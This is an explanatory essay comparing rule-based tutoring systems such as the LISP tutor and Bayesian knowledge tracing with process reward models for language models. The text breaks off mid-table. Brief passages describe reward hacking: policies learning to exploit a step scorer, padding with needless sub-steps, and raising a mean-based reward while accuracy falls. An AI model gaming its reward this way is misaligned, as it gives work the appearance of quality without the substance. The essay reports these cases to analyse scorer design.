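# What rule-based tutoring systems can teach us about process reward models

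## Two kinds of system that mark each step of a solution

Intelligent tutoring systems and process reward models (PRMs) both judge a worked solution one step at a time. A tutoring system responds to each line a student enters while solving a problem on a computer. A PRM is a neural network that scores each step of the reasoning a language model has written out. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of building tutors for algebra, geometry and the programming language LISP, and reports that early evaluations "usually, but not always" showed significant gains for students. More than 125,000 American students used the algebra and geometry tutors in the 2001–2002 school year, according to *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002). PRMs are newer, dating from the 2020s. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes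 them as central both to improving a model's answers by spending more computation on each question and to working out, during training, which parts of a long solution deserve credit.

Rule-based tutors grew out of cognitive psychology and PRMs out of work on reward models for language models, and the similarity between them is mostly apparent in hindsight. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) comes close to making the comparison. Its software places an AI agent inside an existing tutor and converts the tutor's check of each action into a reward, 1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. This is a step-by-step reward like a PRM's, except that hand-written rules compute it. The tutors also have a long history of problems with step size, with steps their rules did not cover, and with students who learned to get round them. The question here is whether to expect the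 same problems in PRMs.

### One wrong line of algebra

Three tickets and a booking fee of 2 pounds cost 20 pounds altogether. How much is one ticket? Somebody writes:

1. Let x be the price of a ticket, so 2 + 3x = 20.
2. 5x = 20.
3. x = 20 ÷ 5.
4. x = 4.

The right answer is 6. Step 2 is wrong because the solver added the 2 and the 3 as though both multiplied x. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* gives this as its example of an error that any experienced human tutor would find familiar.

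An answer check compares 4 with 6 and returns "wrong", but it doesn't show where the mistake is. It can also pass a solution that ought to fail. If the solver had gone on to add the fee back for no good reason and had written x = 6, the check would have passed the solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that automatic grading of final answers misgrades solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

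A rule-based tutor would react at step 2. It contains production rules such as "IF the goal is to find an unknown that has a constant added to it, THEN subtract the constant from both sides." The tutor uses model tracing, which compares the student's line with the lines its rules could produce at that point, and 5x = 20 is not among them. The algebra tutor that Corbett describes leaves a correct entry unchanged, turns a wrong one red, and also shows a short message if the mistake fits a common misconception. VanLehn's made-up message for this case is "You seem to have added 2+3. Is that really appropriate?" The tutor can show such a message only if an author has written a buggy rule for that mistake. According to *Cognitive Tutor Data*, DataShop's guide to the tutors' logs, an error is logged as BUG if its likely source was diagnosed and as ERROR otherwise, but both count against the student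 when the tutor estimates skill.

The student would probably never write steps 3 and 4. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) explains that at each step the student either reaches a correct response or receives it from the last hint in a series.

A PRM takes the whole solution and returns a score for each step, say 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 (invented for illustration). The low second score shows where the error is, but not what it is. Some PRMs write a critique before they score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call these generative and those that output only a score discriminative. The later scores are harder to interpret, because step 4 follows from step 3 but is still false about the tickets. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem in training by supervising their PRM only up to the first incorrect step,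 so it got no direct training in how to score the steps after an error.

### A common definition

Write q for the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ for the earlier steps and sₜ for the current one. A step scorer is any function f that turns these into a verdict vₜ on the current step:

vₜ = f(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

A tutor assigns each step to a category. VanLehn calls the component that does this the "step analyzer" and treats it as a black box that takes a student's line and returns "correct" or "incorrect", sometimes along with the skills behind the line or a description of the error. A discriminative PRM instead gives each step a number, which Zheng and colleagues write as σ(f_θ(q, s₁, …, sₜ)). Here f_θ is a neural network with learned weights θ, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

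The definition leaves open what a verdict means, and designers differ on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes PRM labels that record whether a step is correct, which may not show whether the solution is on track. Other PRMs estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. For a tutor, VanLehn defines "incorrect" by the teaching goals, so a step is incorrect if the tutor ought to comment on it. He mentions that instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which steps were correct in Sherlock, a tutor for repairing aircraft electronics, because time mattered more at one base and the cost of spare parts mattered more at the other.

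### What the verdicts are for

VanLehn describes a tutoring system as two loops. The inner loop runs once per step and gives feedback and hints. The outer loop runs once per problem and chooses the next one. In the algebra tutor, the loops share information. Each verdict on a step updates an estimate of whether the student has learned the skill involved, and the tutor then looks for a problem that uses skills the student still lacks. Corbett's students could see these estimates as a row of bars, and stayed in a section until they had mastered every rule in it. Some teaching software has no inner loop and, like the answer check, marks only the final answer. The two loops can also share information without hand-written rules. *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor built from language models, in which weaknesses that show up during help on one problem influence the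 questions that come next.

PRMs also have two main uses, according to a survey by Zheng and colleagues. One is choosing among solutions, which leaves the policy (the language model that writes them) unchanged. In best-of-N, the policy produces N attempts at the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the user gets the attempt with the highest score. A search can also use these scores to drop unpromising attempts before they are complete.

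The other use is training, where the score becomes a reward and the policy does change. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe the common alternative, an outcome reward. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives the whole response a single number. Training then makes responses that beat a baseline more likely and the others less likely. For the ticket problem, this penalizes all four steps, including the first, which was correct. A process reward can penalize step 2 specifically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. With the scores above, the four rewards are about −0.05, −2.30, −0.11 and −0.05, so nearly all the penalty falls on step 2. The book also lists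 two drawbacks of process rewards, that step labels are expensive and that a policy can learn to exploit the scorer. It describes outcome rewards as simple and cheap wherever a checker exists, but says they do little to separate good steps from bad.

### From step scores to one score

The four logarithms add up to −2.51, which is the logarithm of 0.08, and 0.08 is the product of the four step scores. Lightman and colleagues used this product to rank whole solutions, reading it as the probability that every step is correct. Other rules take the lowest step score, on the view that a chain of reasoning is as good as its worst link, or take the score of the last step. The choice can matter a good deal, as a comparison of the wrong solution with two correct ones shows (all scores again invented):

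| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, four steps, x = 4 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Correct, four steps, x = 6 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct, eight steps, x = 6 | 0.90 at every step | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the short correct solution first, taking the lowest score ranks the long correct one first, and taking the last score ranks the wrong one first. The product penalises length because each extra step multiplies it by a number below 1.

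The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the PRM's scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the product and the minimum suit scores that give the probability that a step is correct. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, multiplying makes no sense, because the estimates overlap and the last one already accounts for the whole solution. Experiments mostly support this. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step's score worked best for a PRM trained on estimated success, whereas earlier work with correctness labels had favoured the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the last step's score only marginally better than the product with its own PRM.

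*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested the rule for combining step scores separately from the scorer. It took pools of 32 solutions to a problem, replaced one solution in each pool with a version of another solution that had a step deleted, and counted how often the top choice changed. The top choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean (the product corrected for length) in all 14 pairings of a scorer with a benchmark. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points, though for one scorer, from the Qwen family, it was small and statistically uncertain. With that scorer, on unedited pools from the MATH-500 benchmark, the two rules chose different solutions for 216 of 500 problems but got almost the same number right (372 and 369). The choice of rule therefore often affects which reasoning a reader sees, but much less often affects whether the answer is correct.

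Tutors seldom need such a rule, because they combine verdicts by skill over many problems, whereas PRM scores are combined within a single solution. In VanLehn's account, though, the chance that a student gets a test question right is roughly the product of the chances that the student has mastered each skill it requires.

### Granularity, coverage and brittleness

Granularity is the size of the step that receives a verdict. If the ticket solver had written the equation and then simply x = 4, a verdict of "wrong" on that line would not show that the addition was wrong and the division was right. Correct lines can be ambiguous too. VanLehn imagines a student who goes straight from 3(x − 3) = 3 to x = 4. The student may have expanded the bracket, divided by 3, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, so the tutor cannot tell which skill to credit. A tutor's designer largely controls step size through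 the boxes on the screen. For PRMs, a step is often the text between two line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues trained their language model to write in that format. Granularity then depends on how the policy writes, and *ScalePRM* (2025) reports models that split simple operations into needless sub-steps when the reward included an average over steps.

Coverage is the share of valid and invalid steps that a scorer can recognise as such. A student might write 3x − 18 = 0 where the rules expect 3x = 18. The algebra is valid, but the tutor may have no rule that produces it. VanLehn finds that designers have three options for a line the tutor cannot classify. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor treats it as wrong, which risks false negatives (right steps scored as wrong). SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, treats it as right, which risks false positives. The third option is to tell the student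 that the tutor does not recognise the line. A discriminative PRM lacks this option because its sigmoid returns a number for any input. Its score for a kind of step missing from its training therefore looks like any other score, and finding such gaps requires a separate test with known errors.

Brittleness is a loss of accuracy or usefulness when the setting changes or when the student or model being scored adapts to the scorer. A PRM trained on school algebra may do badly on proofs, and a tutor's rules for linear equations don't help with quadratics. Adaptation is the more difficult case. VanLehn notes that students who get only right-or-wrong marks may guess rapidly until the tutor accepts a line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

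### Where the comparison is weak

A tutor's verdicts matter for what the student learns from them. VanLehn sees little point in recognising an error when there is nothing useful to tell the student about it. If five common mistakes in multiplying out brackets all call for the same lesson, a tutor gains nothing by distinguishing them. A PRM that picks among finished solutions has no student to teach, and any mistake in its ranking can directly affect the answer.

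People also wrote the tutors' rules by hand. Corbett put the work for a full course at just over 100 hours per classroom hour, including the textbook and teacher training, and Weitekamp and colleagues cite figures as high as 200 to 300 hours per hour of instruction. But when a tutor rejects a good line, an author can look for the faulty or missing rule and fix it. A PRM learns its standard from labelled examples, and its weights contain no such rule to correct. This probably makes its coverage wider and its mistakes harder to trace, so evidence about hand-written rules only partly applies to PRMs.

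The largest difference is how much optimization pressure the scorer faces. A student who guesses at a line may try a handful of versions before one is accepted, and has reasons to learn algebra besides getting steps marked correct. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, over what can be thousands of updates, so a weakness that few students would ever find can become the policy's main source of reward. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions that trained the same policy on the same kind of step scores and changed only the rule for combining them. When the reward was the minimum step score, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's. When it was the mean, which lets extra high-scoring steps dilute a bad one, the reward climbed towards its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points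 below the untrained model's.

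## The LISP tutor: checking each step against production rules

The LISP tutor taught beginners to write short programs and checked almost every symbol they typed. John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in 1983, mainly to test a theory of how people acquire skills. *Dynamic Student Modelling in an Intelligent Tutor for LISP Programming* (Reiser, 1985) describes a system meant to let students produce as much of each solution as possible while giving them immediate feedback on errors. The tutor is a good first case because its designers counted how often the rules did not cover a working program, and later varied the feedback in experiments.

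### Skill as a set of rules

The theory, ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought), separates facts from skills. A student can learn from one sentence in a textbook that the LISP function car returns the first element of a list. Knowing when to use car in a program takes practice, and ACT models that knowledge as production rules. One rule in Anderson and colleagues' 1995 review begins "IF the goal is to get the second element of the list". Its THEN part writes car and sets a subgoal of giving car the tail of the list, which is everything after the first element. If the list is (a b c), the tail is (b c), whose first element is b. Another rule then applies to the subgoal, and this continues until every goal has turned into code.

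*Cognitive Modelling and Intelligent Tutoring* (Anderson, Boyle and colleagues, 1986) puts the LISP model at about 500 rules, enough for the exercises in an introductory textbook. The designers chose the rules' level of detail to suit teaching. They left out how a student finds the keys on a keyboard, for instance, because they assumed students could already type.

Data from the tutor gave some support to treating the rule as the unit of skill. Different rules can produce the same LISP symbol in different contexts, so the researchers could separate practice with a symbol from practice with a rule. Practice with the rule, rather than with the symbol, predicted how quickly and accurately a student would write the next piece of code. This finding supported treating each verdict as evidence about one rule, as the tutor did when it estimated mastery through Bayesian knowledge tracing.

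### Tracing one symbol at a time

A step in this tutor is a single typed symbol, such as a function name or a number. For each one, the tutor starts from the code so far and the goal the student is working on, and does the following:

1. It finds every rule, correct or buggy, whose IF part fits that goal and that code.
2. It works out which symbol each of those rules would write next.
3. It compares these symbols with the one the student typed.
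4. It responds, and if it has accepted the symbol, it updates the code and the goal.

If the symbol matches a correct rule, the tutor accepts it without comment and moves the cursor to the next gap in the program. If it matches two correct rules that belong to different plans, the tutor shows a menu for the student to choose the plan they have in mind. If the symbol matches a buggy rule, the tutor deletes it and shows a message explaining the error. A symbol that matches no rule also counts as wrong, but the tutor has no specific explanation for it. After two unrecognised mistakes on the same step, or three mistakes of the same type, the tutor supplies the correct symbol and explains it.

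In the notation used earlier for step scorers, let C be the set of symbols that the correct rules could write next, and B the set that the buggy rules could write. The verdict on a symbol a is then:

v = right if a is in C, and wrong otherwise

This definition doesn't include B, so a missing buggy rule only leaves the student without an explanation, whereas a missing correct rule makes the tutor reject good code. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, states the same criterion for the later tutors in this family and shows that C need not be a short list. His demonstration tutor for adding 1/6 and 3/8 has to accept 24, 48, 624 or any other common denominator. A rule that picked one at random would almost never match the student's choice, so the tutor's rule checks whether the number the student typed is a common multiple of 6 and 8.

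The tutor doesn't process the exercise text, so an author has to translate each exercise into goals that the rules can work on. Anderson and colleagues admit that it is hard to do this without including part of the solution. A PRM takes the problem as ordinary text, so new problems don't need to be translated.

### Counting down in create-list

The 1995 review follows an imaginary student through an exercise called create-list. The student has to write a function that takes a positive whole number and returns all the numbers from 1 up to it, so that (create-list 8) returns (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8). The instructions tell students to count down, because LISP makes it easy to put a new item on the front of a list. In plain words, the finished program works like this:

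1. Set a counter to the number given, and start a list that holds only that number.
2. If the counter is 1, return the list and stop.
3. Subtract 1 from the counter.
4. Put the counter's new value on the front of the list, and go back to step 2.

With 8 as the input, the list grows from (8) to (7 8) to (6 7 8) and so on. The tutor supplies the outline of the function and balances the brackets, and the student fills the gaps. The imaginary student gets about 30% of the symbols wrong, twice the usual rate, so the example shows most of the tutor's responses:

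| What the student typed | How the tutor responded |
|---|---|
| loop, before creating any variables | A message that the function needs local variables first |
| let, which creates variables | A menu for choosing between the counter and the list of results |
| 1, as the counter's starting value | A message that a constant won't work here, and a question about where the starting value comes from |
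| lop | A question about whether this meant loop |
| The list's name alone, to end the loop | A reminder that a loop needs a special operator to return a value |
| cons, which adds to the front of a list, without storing the result | Encouragement, and a question about how to assign the result to a variable |
| list in place of cons | An example in which list turns 7 and (8) into (7 (8)) and not (7 8) |

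A LISP program could start at 1, count up, add each number to the end of the list and stop at 8, and it would produce the same output as one that counts down. The tutor redirects a student who starts at 1 because the exercise is meant to teach counting down. Running the finished program would not reveal the difference, so a step verdict and a check of the output can disagree even when both are correct. Whether 1 is a wrong step depends on whether the instruction to count down is part of the problem or advice about solving it.

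A step as small as typing the symbol 1 may also reveal little about the student's plan. The student may have planned to count up, or planned to count down and become confused about where to start. The next few lines would probably show which, but the tutor has already intervened. In 1986 Anderson and colleagues described a similar difficulty with a student who is about to write (append (list x) y), which works, where (cons x y) would be better. The comparison is easy to explain once both expressions are complete, but much harder when the student has typed only "append". The researchers considered waiting for a complete expression before commenting, which would also give students a chance to notice their own mistakes.

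Some students who type list for cons don't understand the difference between the two functions, while others know it and have a momentary lapse. The typed symbol is the same in both cases. The tutors of 1986 treated every error as a misunderstanding and gave a full explanation, although a student who had used the rule correctly many times might have needed only a pointer to the error.

### Why students had to stay on a recognised path

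The tutor can easily match a symbol to a rule if it has correctly identified the rules behind the earlier symbols. Otherwise, the number of possible rule sequences multiplies. Suppose three rules could apply at each of six points in a program. If the tutor waited until the end to identify the ones the student had used, it would have 3⁶ = 729 sequences to consider. If it identified each rule before the student moved on, it would make only 6 × 3 = 18 comparisons. These numbers are invented, but Anderson and colleagues report this kind of exponential growth when a student plans several moves without typing anything.

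The original LISP tutor kept the numbers down by controlling what students could do. They had to enter code from the top down and from left to right, resolve any ambiguity through a menu when it arose, and correct each error before continuing, so the program on the screen never contained more than one bug. The 1986 report contrasts this with PROUST, a system by Johnson and Soloway that gave feedback on the errors remaining in a program and so had to disentangle several bugs at once.

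Even with these restrictions, speed was a problem. A rule system that solves problems needs to find only one good next move, but a tutor needs to find every move a student might reasonably make, before the student loses patience. The researchers made the LISP tutor faster by computing part of the solution space in advance. They still had to limit the size of the exercises, because longer problems took more computation to trace even when they required no new knowledge.

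Students disliked having to stop for menus. Experienced programmers also disliked the immediate corrections, though novices generally welcomed them. Later tutors let students leave a recognised path for a while, but still gave help aimed at getting them back onto one.

A PRM avoids the search because it scores the text directly, without having to identify the writer's plan. But it also loses the guarantee, which the restrictions gave the original LISP tutor, that every symbol being checked follows correct code. The tutor therefore never had to judge the steps after an error.

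### What the feedback changed

The first evaluation was in autumn 1984, in a short course at Carnegie Mellon. The students attended lectures and worked through a fixed set of exercises, one group with the tutor and the other in a standard LISP environment. The tutor group finished the exercises in 30% less time and scored 43% better on the final test, a difference of one standard deviation. That is a large effect, but the comparison can't show what caused it, because the tutor group had a special editor, hints and explanations as well as verdicts on each symbol. Two years later Anderson and colleagues wrote that they still had "no truly satisfactory evaluations" of their tutors.

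A later experiment came closer to isolating the feedback. Corbett and Anderson built four versions of the tutor with the same exercises and similar editing tools, and each student used one of them for five lessons, from the basics up to recursion (functions that call themselves). The students then took one test on paper and another in an ordinary LISP environment. The 1995 review gives the average scores:

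| Version | Feedback while the student writes a program | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A message at each error, which the student must correct at once | 55% |
| Flagging | Errors in bold type, with messages on request and correction left to the student | 55% |
| On demand | A check of the code whenever the student asks for one | 58% |
| No step feedback | Only a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct | 43% |

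Test scores did not differ reliably among the three groups with step feedback, and all three scored higher than the fourth group. Completion times differed more clearly. Students with immediate feedback finished fastest, followed by the flagging group and then the on-demand group. Students without step feedback took about three times as long as those with immediate feedback. They also failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, while the other versions required a working solution before a student could move on. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lower test scores to those unsolved exercises. If they are right, step feedback improved scores by getting students to a correct solution, and its timing mainly affected speed. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, also report the fastest completion with immediate feedback and equal test results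 across the three versions with tutoring.

The fourth version is close to an outcome reward, since it judged only the complete program. The comparison favours feedback on steps, but not quite as strongly as the scores suggest, because the other three versions also offered hints on what to do next. A student who can ask for the next correct move will usually finish.

The advantage also seems to depend on how difficult the work is. *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (Corbett and Anderson, 1990) reports an earlier trial with 55 students that used the same four kinds of feedback for only the first two lessons, where most students could solve the exercises unaided. There was no significant difference in test scores or completion times. The immediate-feedback group had the lowest average score, 55% against 70 to 75% for the others, but dropout and absence had left the groups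 poorly matched. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

It did find that students behaved differently during practice. When they first needed a rule in the second lesson, students with immediate feedback typed a suitable symbol 83% of the time, compared with 59 to 62% in the other groups. They also took longer, averaging 18.9 seconds against 11.5 to 15.7. Corbett and Anderson suggest that they had become more cautious because the tutor reacted strongly to each mistake. Despite their greater accuracy, they did not do measurably better on the test, so a high rate of accepted steps was a poor sign of extra learning. Students also seldom used the control they had. Only 3 of the 11 students in the on-demand group ever asked the tutor to check their code.

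Another experiment compared a version that explained errors with one that only marked them as wrong. The explanations helped during practice but not on later tests. During practice, students who received them made errors on 15% of rule uses instead of 22%, and corrected 65% of their errors at the first attempt instead of 38%. On a quiz straight after the exercises, students with explanations scored 90% and those without scored 91%. On the final exam the scores were 76% and 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

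Explanations may still teach students something. Students in this experiment had enough exercises to reach a high level either way, so the messages could save them time without raising their final scores. In the geometry tutor, where students did a fixed number of problems, carefully rewritten messages did improve later achievement. In the LISP tutor, though, most of the benefit seems to have come from telling students whether a step was right and letting them correct it. Later tutors made less use of diagnosis. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997) write in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that their tutors reject unrecognised actions and do not try to diagnose misconceptions.

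### Working programs that the rules missed

Buggy rules never covered all the mistakes students made. In 1986 Anderson and colleagues reported that theirs covered about 80% of errors at best. The rest were too rare, or too far from a correct answer, for the researchers to explain. These gaps rarely caused the tutor to misjudge a symbol, because it marked unexplained symbols as wrong and they usually were.

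Gaps in the correct rules were potentially more serious. The immediate-feedback version stopped the student at the first symbol its rules didn't recognise, so it could never receive a complete program that they didn't recognise. The other three versions could, so they ran any unrecognised program on a set of test cases and accepted it if it produced the right results. According to the 1995 review, only about 5% of the unrecognised solutions worked.

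So when the rules failed to recognise a finished program, the program was faulty about 95% of the time. For this material, treating "unrecognised" as "wrong" was a reasonable policy. The share of working programs that the rules missed can differ from the remaining 5%, because it also depends on how many programs the rules recognised. Suppose they recognised 800 programs, all of which worked, and failed to recognise another 200, of which 10 (5%) worked. They would have missed 10 of 810 working programs, or 1.2%. If they had recognised only 100 working programs, and the same 10 of 200 unrecognised ones had worked, they would have missed 10 of 110, or 9%.

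The flagging version may also have made unusual programs rarer. It put code in bold whenever its rules didn't recognise it, and those rules favoured a small number of roughly optimal solutions. Students knew that flagged code might still work, but in the five-lesson experiment they fixed flagged errors immediately 80% of the time. A student with a sound but unusual idea may well have abandoned it before finishing a program that the fallback could test. Students using the on-demand version were under less of this pressure, since they usually wrote a full draft before asking for feedback, and students without step feedback were under none. The review gives one figure for all three versions, so it doesn't show how much the flags affected how often students wrote unusual programs.

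The fallback protected students from some false negatives by giving up the finer standard that the rules applied to each step. For example, it would have accepted a version of create-list that counted up.

The tutor missed few programs in large part because the exercises were short, the tutor supplied the outline of each function, and the instructions often specified the method. About 500 rules could cover most of the sensible ways to write such programs. A larger project would allow many more designs, and the limits on tracing had already kept the exercises small.

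This suggests that learned scorers will also be most reliable on short problems with few sensible solutions, and will tend to mark down correct but unusual steps. Those false negatives will be easy to miss unless someone checks the rejected solutions another way, as the LISP tutor did with its test cases.

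## Bayesian knowledge tracing: estimating mastery from right and wrong steps

A tutor can match a step to a production rule without establishing that the student has learned the rule. The student may have typed the right symbol by luck, or mistyped one they know well. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) therefore treats each right or wrong step as uncertain evidence and estimates the probability that a student has learned each rule. The tutor uses these estimates to choose problems. In *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, Corbett and Anderson (1992) applied the method to a later version of the LISP tutor. In *StanBKT*, Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) still count BKT among the most widely used models of student knowledge.

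Nobody can directly observe whether a student knows a rule. Tutoring researchers could at least compare their estimates of mastery with test scores, but they still argued for years about what the estimates meant.

### Four numbers for each rule

BKT is a hidden Markov model, which describes something unobserved that changes over time and affects what an observer sees. Here the unobserved thing has two states: the student has learned the rule, or has not. Each rule has four parameters:

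- The prior is the probability that the student knew the rule before first using it in the tutor.
- The learning rate, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
- The guess rate, G, is the probability of a right step from a student who doesn't know the rule.
- The slip rate, S, is the probability of a wrong step from a student who does.

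The standard version assumes that a student who has learned a rule never forgets it. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes the calculation as a variation on one Atkinson published in 1972, in work on learning foreign vocabulary.

Let L be the current estimate that the student knows the rule. It starts at the prior. When a verdict arrives, Bayes' theorem gives K, the probability that the student already knew the rule when taking the step:

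After a right step: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong step: K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top of each fraction is the probability that the student knows the rule and gets this result. The bottom is the total probability of the result. A second calculation then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule from this opportunity:

New L = K + (1 − K)T

The learning rate is the same whether the step was right or wrong. The parameters also give a prediction for the next step that uses the rule:

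Chance of a right step = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

The researchers set the parameters in advance by fitting these equations to the records of a representative group of students who had already worked through the curriculum. The programming tutor then gave each student problems from a section until L reached 0.95 for every rule in that section. The mathematics tutors in schools used the same threshold but capped the number of problems because class time was limited. At one Pittsburgh high school, an average of only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before reaching the cap.

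### From one right step to mastery

Suppose a rule has a prior of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1 (all invented). The chance that the first step is right is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, of which 0.36 comes from the case where the student knows the rule. If the step is right, K, the probability that the student knows the rule, becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75. Adding the chance that the student has just learned the rule, 0.25 × 0.1, gives a new estimate of 0.775.

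| Steps so far | K, after the latest verdict | L, after the chance to learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.400 |
| Right | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Right, right | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Right, right, right | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Right, wrong | 0.301 | 0.371 |

Two right steps leave the estimate just short of the 0.95 threshold, and a third takes it past. If the student makes an error after the first right step, the estimate falls below where it started, and the student then needs three more right steps in a row to reach the threshold. One error outweighs one success because, with these parameters, a wrong step is eight times as likely from a student who doesn't know the rule (0.8 against 0.1), while a right step is only 4.5 times as likely from one who does (0.9 against 0.2).

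Errors can't push the estimate to zero, because every step brings another chance to learn. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (Van de Sande, 2013) shows that under a long run of errors the estimate settles at (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S), which is about 0.11 here.

The 0.95 threshold applies to the probability that a student knows the skill, not to accuracy. A student exactly at the threshold has a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865 chance of getting the next step right.

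Besides luck and carelessness, guess and slip also cover partial knowledge, a weaker version of the correct rule, and mistakes by the program that marks the step, according to *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007). Beck and Chang worked with Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which uses speech recognition to judge whether a child has read a word correctly and tends to accept misreadings. False positives from a step scorer like this raise the guess rate, and false negatives raise the slip rate. BKT can therefore allow for a scorer's average error rate, but it can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

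### How well the estimates predicted test scores

Early work with the programming tutor used the same four parameters for every student, which caused a predictable error. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, quote Corbett and Anderson's observation that the model underestimated above-average students and overestimated below-average ones. As a result, the stronger students did more exercises than they needed, and the weaker students did too few.

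Corbett and Anderson responded by giving each student four weights, one for each type of parameter, based on the student's error count. The tutor converts a parameter to odds, multiplies them by the student's weight for that parameter, and converts the result back to a probability. If a rule has a learning rate of 0.1 and the student's weight for learning rates is 2, the odds go from 1/9 to 2/9 and the learning rate becomes about 0.18.

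Corbett and colleagues report a test of this adjusted version with 25 students, who worked through five sections of the programming course until they had reached the threshold for every rule. This took 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. The students took three tests along the way, and the researchers compared their scores with the model's predictions:

| Test | Actual average | Predicted average | Correlation across students |
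|---|---|---|---|
| After section 1 | 88% | 94% | 0.24 |
| After section 4 | 81% | 89% | 0.36 |
| After section 5 | 81% | 86% | 0.66 |

The predicted average scores were close to the actual averages, though always too high. Predictions for individual students were weaker. Only on the last test was the correlation between predicted and actual scores clearly reliable, and even there the predictions accounted for less than half of the variation in scores. The first test was easy, so there was little variation to predict.

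Working to the threshold did raise scores. Of these students, 56% got at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group of 21 who did only the required problems. But the threshold group also did about three-quarters more problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from BKT's choices and how much from extra practice.

Two further studies looked for the cause of the overestimates. Students did not seem to have tried less hard on the test than in the tutor, since those who fell short of their predicted scores had spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting did not seem to be the cause either, since the time between learning the material and taking the test made no difference to the size of the error. Corbett and colleagues favour a third explanation, that some students had learned rules that worked on the tutor's problems but not on the test. For example, a student might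 have learned to use whichever operator did not yet have a tick beside it in the tutor's display of skills. That would produce right steps and a rising estimate in the tutor, but the test did not include the display.

The researchers measured students' factual knowledge of LISP separately from the step records, and the results supported this explanation. The less a student knew, the more the model overestimated their test score (a correlation of −0.63). When the researchers added the factual scores to the model and tried it with 16 students, the average prediction for the third test fell from 90% to 85%, matching the actual average, and the correlation between predicted and actual individual scores rose from 0.57 to 0.81. The sample was very small, but the second test showed a similar improvement.

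The researchers then compared the ordinary tutor with a version that gave extra feedback on facts about data structures and what each operator does. Both groups worked to the same 0.95 threshold and needed almost the same number of problems, an average of 39.8 for the ordinary group and 38.7 for the extra-feedback group. On the test that drew on those facts, the ordinary group averaged 86% and the extra-feedback group 96%. Half of the ordinary group scored at least 90%, compared with 90% of the extra-feedback group. The tutor estimated that both groups had mastered the same rules, so its estimates did not reflect the difference in test scores.

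### When one rule is really two

BKT also depends on a correct list of skills. In one lesson of the Algebra II tutor, students calculated the height of an object thrown upwards. One problem gave the height of a cannonball after x seconds as −16x² + 640x and asked for its height after 5 seconds and after 7. The tutor counted both calculations as uses of a single rule.

In the lesson's records, errors fell from the first question to the second within a problem, then tended to rise again at the start of the next problem. Corbett and colleagues infer that students had to recall the method for the first question but could repeat what they had just done for the second. BKT gave a learning rate of 0.44 when fitted to all the answers together, but when fitted separately it gave 0.22 for the first question in each problem and 0.94 for the second. A tutor using the combined rate would estimate that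 students learned the method twice as fast as they did.

Another rule in the same lesson covered writing the formula. Errors fell over the first three problems, then jumped on the fourth, the first to include a constant term. Students needed something new at that point, but the tutor had only one rule for writing the formula. The researchers found these cases by looking at the curve for each skill, where a mismatch shows up as a bump or a zigzag, though a smooth curve is less informative.

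### Three models with the same learning curve

Beck and Chang argued that a good fit might reveal very little about knowledge. They compared three sets of parameters, which they named Knowledge, Guess and Reading Tutor. All three have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. The last three columns follow from the BKT equations and describe the average student:

| Parameter set | Prior | Guess rate | Right on 1st opportunity | Right on 10th | Knows the skill by the 10th |
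|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0 | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 79% | 75% |
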